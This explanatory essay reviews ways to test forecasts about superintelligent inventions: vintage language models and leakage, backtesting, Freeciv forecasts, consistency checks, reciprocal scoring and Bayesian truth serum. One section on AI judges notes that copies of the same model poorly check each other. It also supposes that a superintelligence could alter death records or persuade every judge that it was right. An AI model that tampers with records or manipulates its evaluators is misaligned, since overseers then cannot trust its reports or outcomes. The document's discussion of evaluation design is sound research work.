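In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson discusses an experiment in which the promise of refunds distorted betting prices. Coin A landed heads 60% of the time. Coin B had a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always landed tails. Traders bet on whether each coin would land heads, and the organisers revealed the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. They then flipped the coin with the higher price and refunded the bets on the other. Before the reveal, traders priced coin B far above coin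 A, although it was slightly less likely to land heads, because they knew they would get their money back if it turned out to be the tails coin.

Hanson says the distortion occurs when people learn something new between making a forecast and making the decision it depends on. He recommends asking for forecasts just before the decision and letting people with inside information take part. For the treatment, it would be simpler to change the condition to something that happens before the results are known, such as the first patient joining a trial.

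### An AI as judge of its own claims

A superintelligence could claim to have cured ageing, and people might need AI to check the evidence. That AI could be the inventor itself, a copy of it, or another product of the same company.

Copies of the same model make poor checks on each other. Bosse and colleagues had three agents, all based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, settle their 1,499 questions. On their own, the three would not have annulled any. When they disagreed, a fourth agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, also judged the question, and it annulled five. Gemini tended to accept search results without checking whether the question allowed those sources. A human expert then checked a random sample of 100 answers and found four errors.

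Errors like these affect how people should forecast. If a judge gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, an impossible invention still has a 5% chance of a "yes". A forecaster who wants a good score should then say 5%, not 0%, so the forecast partly reflects the judge's error rate.

For now, the best remedy is to use judges from competing developers and have people check a random sample of their decisions. The expert used by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes to check each question, so a sample of 100 would take about 22 hours. The inventor's company should also have no say in choosing the judges.

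Questions about what an invention does also help, because people can count how many of the 10,000 participants are still alive without knowing how the treatment works. But the count requires honest records. Nobody knows a reliable way to score the forecast if a superintelligence could alter the death records or persuade every judge that it was right.

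## How can forecasters be tested before a superintelligence exists?

A forecast about a superintelligence's inventions may take decades to resolve, but governments need to know much sooner whose forecasts to trust. Researchers have looked for tests that give results now. They can test forecasters on periods of history that have already ended, ask them to predict the work of an AI stronger than themselves and then run the AI to check, or compare forecasts with one another instead of with events.

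### Asking a model from the past

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. People can't forget what has happened since 1930, but a model with that cutoff date contains no information about it. The AI safety researcher Owain Evans coined the term and explained the idea in a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*.

A model trained on nothing later than 2019 could forecast the next five years, and researchers could score it immediately. They could also give it the news from early 2020 and ask how the pandemic would develop over the following six months, which human forecasters found difficult. Evans would test invention by asking a model with a 1989 cutoff for ideas that people now know to be good, such as the web and quantum computing. Demis Hassabis has proposed the harder test of whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as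 Einstein did in 1915.

Researchers could ask about functions and designs separately. These are examples of questions for a model from 1930:

| Function question | What happened | Design question |
|---|---|---|
| Will factories be making aircraft that can hover by 1950? | Yes | Will they have one large rotor on top and a small one on the tail? |
| Will offices be copying pages onto ordinary paper without liquid chemicals by 1965? | Yes | Will the copiers use static electricity to make powder stick to the paper? |
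| Will airships carry more passengers across the Atlantic than aeroplanes in 1965? | No | None |
| Will doctors have a cure for the common cold by 1965? | No | None |

The list needs failures as well as successes. If it included only real inventions, a model that gave everything a 90% chance would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the same model would score 0.41.

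Even a balanced list helps the model somewhat, because whoever wrote it knew which inventions became important. Researchers could reduce this problem by taking the questions from magazines, patents and prize competitions of the time.

### What the first vintage models show

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents a vintage model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Its training data consisted of 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents.

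To see how well talkie anticipated the future, they measured its surprise at nearly 5,000 short descriptions of dated events from the New York Times. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so its surprise is:

Surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / length of the text in bytes

The model's prediction error, measured in bits per byte, increased for descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. For a 100-byte description, a rise from 1.2 to 1.5 bits per byte means that the model assigns the text a probability 2³⁰, or about a billion, times lower.

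Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) found a similar pattern with TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Its measured surprise began to rise for events around 1913, while an ordinary modern model's stayed roughly flat.

These results suggest that the cutoffs mostly work, but they are weak evidence of foresight. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar test of a classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840. A model whose training collection contained the history used as the test also showed about 9% more surprise at events after 1840 than a modern model did. The measure therefore depends on how much text about a period a model was trained on. Unfamiliar words in a description could also raise a model's surprise, even if the model would have expected the event.

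A more informative test would pair each real event with a false one in the same style and check which the model rates as more likely. There is even less evidence about predicting inventions. Levine and colleagues gave the helicopter, xerography (the dry copying process) and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as examples of what a vintage model might try to arrive at, but their published results don't include a test of this.

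Researchers tested whether models that had never read about digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. The models solved only very simple problems. In the best example, one model, talkie, was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

### Leakage

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of the laws he had signed. Roosevelt was first elected in 1932, so a model trained on nothing written after 1930 couldn't have learned this. Talkie could also give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. This problem, in which information from after the cutoff reaches the model, is called leakage.

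Leakage often comes from documents with the wrong date, or from old books with modern introductions. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and traced it to a series of volumes that began before 1913. The library's records gave the year the series started, so later volumes got through the filter.

Modern facts can also leak into the training text when scanned pages are transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription systems sometimes insert such facts, so they used older software that makes many more mistakes. In their experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from the older software's transcriptions as from human ones. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70%.

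Luo and colleagues estimated how much had leaked by asking models about events. By their more lenient standard, talkie's answers showed knowledge of only 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, but also of only 53.3% of the earlier events, which it had a fair chance to learn about. If leaked events are as hard to recall as earlier ones, the share that leaked is closer to 1.7% (0.9 / 53.3). Even one leak, such as a 1940 article about helicopters, could invalidate a test of invention.

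Evans points out a kind of leakage that no filter can remove. People decide which documents to keep based on what they later care about. If libraries kept more papers by successful inventors than by their forgotten rivals, the training data for a model with a 1930 cutoff would contain too much about the ideas that later worked.

Telling a modern model to pretend that it's 1930 would be much easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much that knowledge can matter. A modern model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of existing evidence, as Einstein's relativity was. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the real names, but 48% of the time when the researchers disguised them, close to the 50% expected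 from guessing. It still always recognised relativity, because the disguise left the algebra of its famous formula unchanged.

### Why a weak model's failure says little

Vintage models are far less capable than the best modern AI. Evans says that a modern model might need 50 trillion words of training text, nearly 200 times as much as talkie had. On a test of common sense, talkie scored 49.8%, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about how people wrote and thought between 1831 and 1930. Vintage models were best at recognising authentic answers as likely, but they couldn't compete with commercial models at writing their own answers, which is the skill an inventor needs.

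If talkie fails to come up with xerography, either nobody could have foreseen it in 1930 or an abler forecaster could have. Talkie's failure is almost no evidence that xerography was unforeseeable if a model this weak would fail 98% of the time even on inventions that such a forecaster could foresee. Someone who was 50% sure beforehand that xerography was unforeseeable should be only 50.5% sure afterward (1 / (1 + 0.98)). A success would be much stronger evidence that it was foreseeable, provided that the researchers could rule out leakage.

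The strongest models have the opposite problem. Epoch AI describes a "pastcasting" test in which AI forecasters answer questions that have already resolved, using a frozen copy of the web. The frozen copy keeps later information out of their searches, but it can't remove what they learned in training. The questions must therefore be about events after their training data ended, which for a new model was usually only months ago. For now, researchers can test a weak model on decades of history or a strong one on very little.

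Evans suggests that a company train a model on documents in date order, save a copy when it reaches 2021, and then continue training the original. The copy would be nearly as capable as a modern model, and researchers could test its predictions against several years of real events. He estimates that training a leading model could cost more than $200 million, but most of that money would also go toward the modern version. For earlier cutoff dates, Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

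### Backtesting research questions

Forecasters can also predict which questions scientists will go on to answer. In August 2026, Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, published a way to test this and tried it on astronomy:

1. Choose a cutoff date, such as the end of 2020.
2. Have a system write research questions using only papers from before that date.
3. Freeze the questions so that nobody can improve them later.
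4. Collect papers from after the cutoff and find the ones most relevant to each question.
5. Judge whether those papers answered the question, partly addressed it, asked it without answering it or ignored it.
6. Judge separately whether they supported or refuted the assumption behind the question.

Astronomers later investigated all ten questions from the first trial. One question challenged a claim that the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458b contained very little water, and three later studies refuted that claim.

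A larger trial showed that a score of ten out of ten is easy to achieve. Later papers took up 96% of the questions that a language model produced when simply asked for some, so such a model would get ten out of ten about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). Even with random questions built from templates, later papers took up 73%.

Later papers answered 15% of the language model's questions, compared with 39% of those from methods that began with patterns in the earlier evidence. Across several cutoff dates, the language model's questions were no more likely to be answered than the random ones, so it seemed able to predict what astronomers would discuss but not what they would soon find out.

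Judging the results was also difficult. Two people who labelled the same questions had an agreement score, κ, of only 0.17:

κ = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If chance would produce 40% agreement, a κ of 0.17 means the two people agreed about 50% of the time. The leading AI judges agreed with each other much more, with a κ of 0.60. But when Mao compared AI judges with one of the two people, a professional annotator, κ was only 0.17 to 0.26. Checking only whether the AI judges agreed with each other would therefore have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

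Mao has since frozen 200 new questions and will score the answers against papers published from 2027 to 2030. No model can have read those papers yet, so this trial will avoid leakage entirely.

### Predicting a stronger AI and then running it

All the discoveries in these historical tests came from people, so a forecaster could do well on the tests and still be unable to predict a much more capable inventor. To test that directly, researchers need an inventor that is better than the forecaster, and AI companies produce one whenever they finish a stronger model. Before running the new model on a set of problems, they could ask people and older models to predict what it will achieve.

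The closest existing experiments use the strategy game Freeciv. Lee and colleagues save a game at turn 60 and give forecasters a report on each civilization's cities, money and technology. The forecasters then predict what will be true at various points up to turn 270. In one test of causal forecasts, a civilization received 500 extra gold and the saved game was otherwise unchanged.

In the main test, nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313. Some therefore did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The nine models' average error rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead.

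So far, each forecast's score has depended on a single continuation of the game. Lee and colleagues suggest replaying the same situation many times with different random events. If a civilization conquered its neighbour in 70 of 100 replays, researchers could compare a forecast with 70%. A forecast of 70% would then have no error, whereas on a single replay it would get a Brier score of 0.09 if the conquest happened and 0.49 if it didn't.

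*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), a companion study cited by Lee and colleagues, tested forecasts of Freeciv games in which sudden wars and conquests broke trends. For the most distant turns, civilizations' treasuries fell below the model's forecast range about half the time, though the model had given this only a 10% chance. The arrival of superintelligence could also break trends, so forecasters who are overconfident in the game may be overconfident about inventions.

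Freeciv tests whether forecasters understand causes, but not whether they can predict a more capable inventor, because the game's computer players follow fixed rules and aren't smarter than the forecasters. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a newer test based on the same game, cautions that good results don't validate policy recommendations for human societies.

#### A proposed test for inventions

Researchers could adapt the idea to inventions in the following way. This is a proposal, not an experiment that anyone has reported.

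1. Engineers choose 200 design problems that a computer can check by simulation, such as making a bridge support lighter without weakening it.
2. People and several generations of older AI estimate the probability that the new model will reach various levels of performance with a fixed amount of computing. They also describe the designs they expect.
3. An independent group seals the forecasts and runs the new model 20 times on each problem.
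4. The group scores the function forecasts and the design forecasts separately, and compares the scores across forecasters of different ability.

If Yudkowsky's account of Vingean uncertainty is right, design forecasts should get worse as the gap in ability grows, but function forecasts should stay much more accurate. But suppose tests gave function forecasts a Brier score of 0.12 when the inventor was one generation ahead, 0.16 for two generations and 0.20 for three. If that trend continued, the forecasts would be no better than always saying 50%, which scores 0.25, once the gap exceeded about four generations. That would be a strong reason to distrust function forecasts about a superintelligence.

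Some problems could be set in a simulated world with unfamiliar laws of physics. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes such worlds to test whether AI can discover simple theories. They would also be useful for testing forecasters, because neither the forecasters nor the new model could rely on designs they had read about. The researchers would know the hidden laws, so they could often tell whether the new model failed to invent a device because the device was impossible or because the model wasn't clever enough.

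Good results could still give people too much confidence. The gap between two generations of AI may be tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. The forecasters would also know what the new model was trying to do and how much computing power it had, while a superintelligence's aims and resources are among the hardest things to predict. Because every problem would be solved on a computer, the test would leave out slow experiments and construction.

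### Are the forecasts consistent?

Some forecasting mistakes can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same US presidential election. Someone could sell the forecaster a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays $1 if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI forecasters on ten consistency rules, including the multiplication rule for conditional forecasts.

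Forecasters' probabilities can be checked for consistency before anyone knows the outcome. If a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2040 a 40% chance, and a lifelong malaria vaccine a 50% chance if superintelligence arrives by then, they must give both happening a 20% chance. If they say 30%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

The size of a violation also matters, since even a good forecaster's answers vary a little. For a question and its opposite, Paleka and colleagues measure it as follows, where p is the probability that something happens and q the probability that it doesn't:

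Violation = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Answers of 50% and 60% give a violation of about 0.01, the threshold used for failing the check. Answers of 89% and 1% also have a total ten percentage points away from 100%, but their violation is about 0.06, because an error matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain.

AI forecasters that were more consistent were generally more accurate on questions that had already resolved. The correlation was above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but other checks were of little use for predicting accuracy. However, adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy certain rules made it more consistent on those rules but not on others, and didn't improve its accuracy as measured by its Brier score.

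Consistency checks are better at finding careless forecasters than at identifying good ones, because consistent forecasts can still be wrong. In 1900, someone certain that aeroplanes were impossible could have given a 0% chance to an aeroplane flying by 1910, 0% to one crossing the English Channel by then, and 100% to neither happening. Those forecasts are consistent with each other, but both events happened.

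### Predicting what other forecasters will say

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward effort on questions that nobody can settle. The method divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more money for getting closer to it. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and forecast well do best by trying to work out the true answer.

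Karger and colleagues first tried the method on questions whose answers could soon be checked. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to predict ten things for the end of the month, including oil prices and COVID-19 cases. A group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The table shows each group's typical error relative to the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

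| Group | How to win a prize | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Control | By lottery | −0.34 |
| Brier scoring | Be close to the real outcome | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Be close to the superforecasters' answers | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | Be close to the real outcome | −0.87 |

Reciprocal scoring worked about as well as rewarding accuracy. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that people considered possible.

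They then used the method on a question whose answer can't be checked. In summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83.

The forecasters had also predicted the number of deaths without any new policy, which people could check later. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but there were almost 317,000 by the end of September. These forecasts were much too low despite the close agreement about policies. If the other team's median for 2020 was also near 280,000, a forecaster who had correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

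Reciprocal scoring has a serious problem when applied to forecasts about superintelligence. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and reciprocal scoring would have rewarded them for continuing to do so.

People can also agree without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They would win whether they all said zero, all said 100 million after a quick search, or all said 500 million after careful research. The remedy is to include someone the others know will always do the research.

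A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't. Large teams help if the information is available to anyone who looks. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But a chemist's judgement about whether a molecular factory would work may depend on years of experience that no one on the other team has. To get a good score, the chemist should ignore that judgement and predict what the other team will say. In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 people who answered a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

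In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend the method for long-range scenarios that are hard to score objectively. They argue that it would be worthwhile even if it improved only forecasts of the next one to five years.

### What did the experts' 23% mean?

A prediction of what other people will say can easily be mistaken for a prediction about the world. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI shortens years of research to days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

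However, the experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

The two numbers can be very different. Let p be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Suppose the expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it weren't. The share they should expect is:

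Expected share = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

An expert who gave rapid progress only a 10% chance would then expect 27% of the panel to choose it. An expected share of 23% would mean the expert gave it only about a 4% chance. If the expert thought the panel would always be unanimous and correct, the same answer would mean a 23% chance. We can't infer experts' beliefs from their answers without knowing what each expert assumed about the panel. Some participants probably also misread the question, and at least one said he had.

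The institute had good reason to ask experts to predict the panel's votes, because the votes can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Critics replied that they mainly wanted to know what the experts themselves believed. The institute could ask each expert for both their own estimate and their prediction of the panel's votes, and score only the prediction.

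### Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a method that uses both kinds of answer. Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own opinion and for their prediction of how many others will share it. They earn points for predicting the shares accurately and for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted:

Score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

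The average is geometric. Suppose 30% of a group of chemists say a molecular factory could work, but the average prediction of that share was 20%. The chemists who said "yes" score ln(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.41. If the average prediction for "no" was 80%, those who said "no" score ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −0.13, even though they are the majority.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Chemists who believe the factory could work will usually expect more support for that view than their colleagues do. They should therefore think the group underestimates how common their view is, so "yes" is their best answer. The argument depends on having a large group whose members would interpret the same evidence in the same way. Karger and colleagues cite research showing that the method makes people more honest in online surveys.

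Prelec and others later used the same idea to choose between answers. In one example, they asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly said yes and expected others to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg also expected most people to say yes. "No" was therefore more common than people predicted, so the method picked it over the majority's answer.

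Unlike reciprocal scoring, Bayesian truth serum can correct an error that most forecasters share, but only if a minority know better and realise that most people disagree with them. There may be such people for molecular manufacturing, where the dispute is about known chemistry. For an invention that depends on science nobody has discovered, the method would have no correct answer to pick out, even if every forecaster answered honestly.
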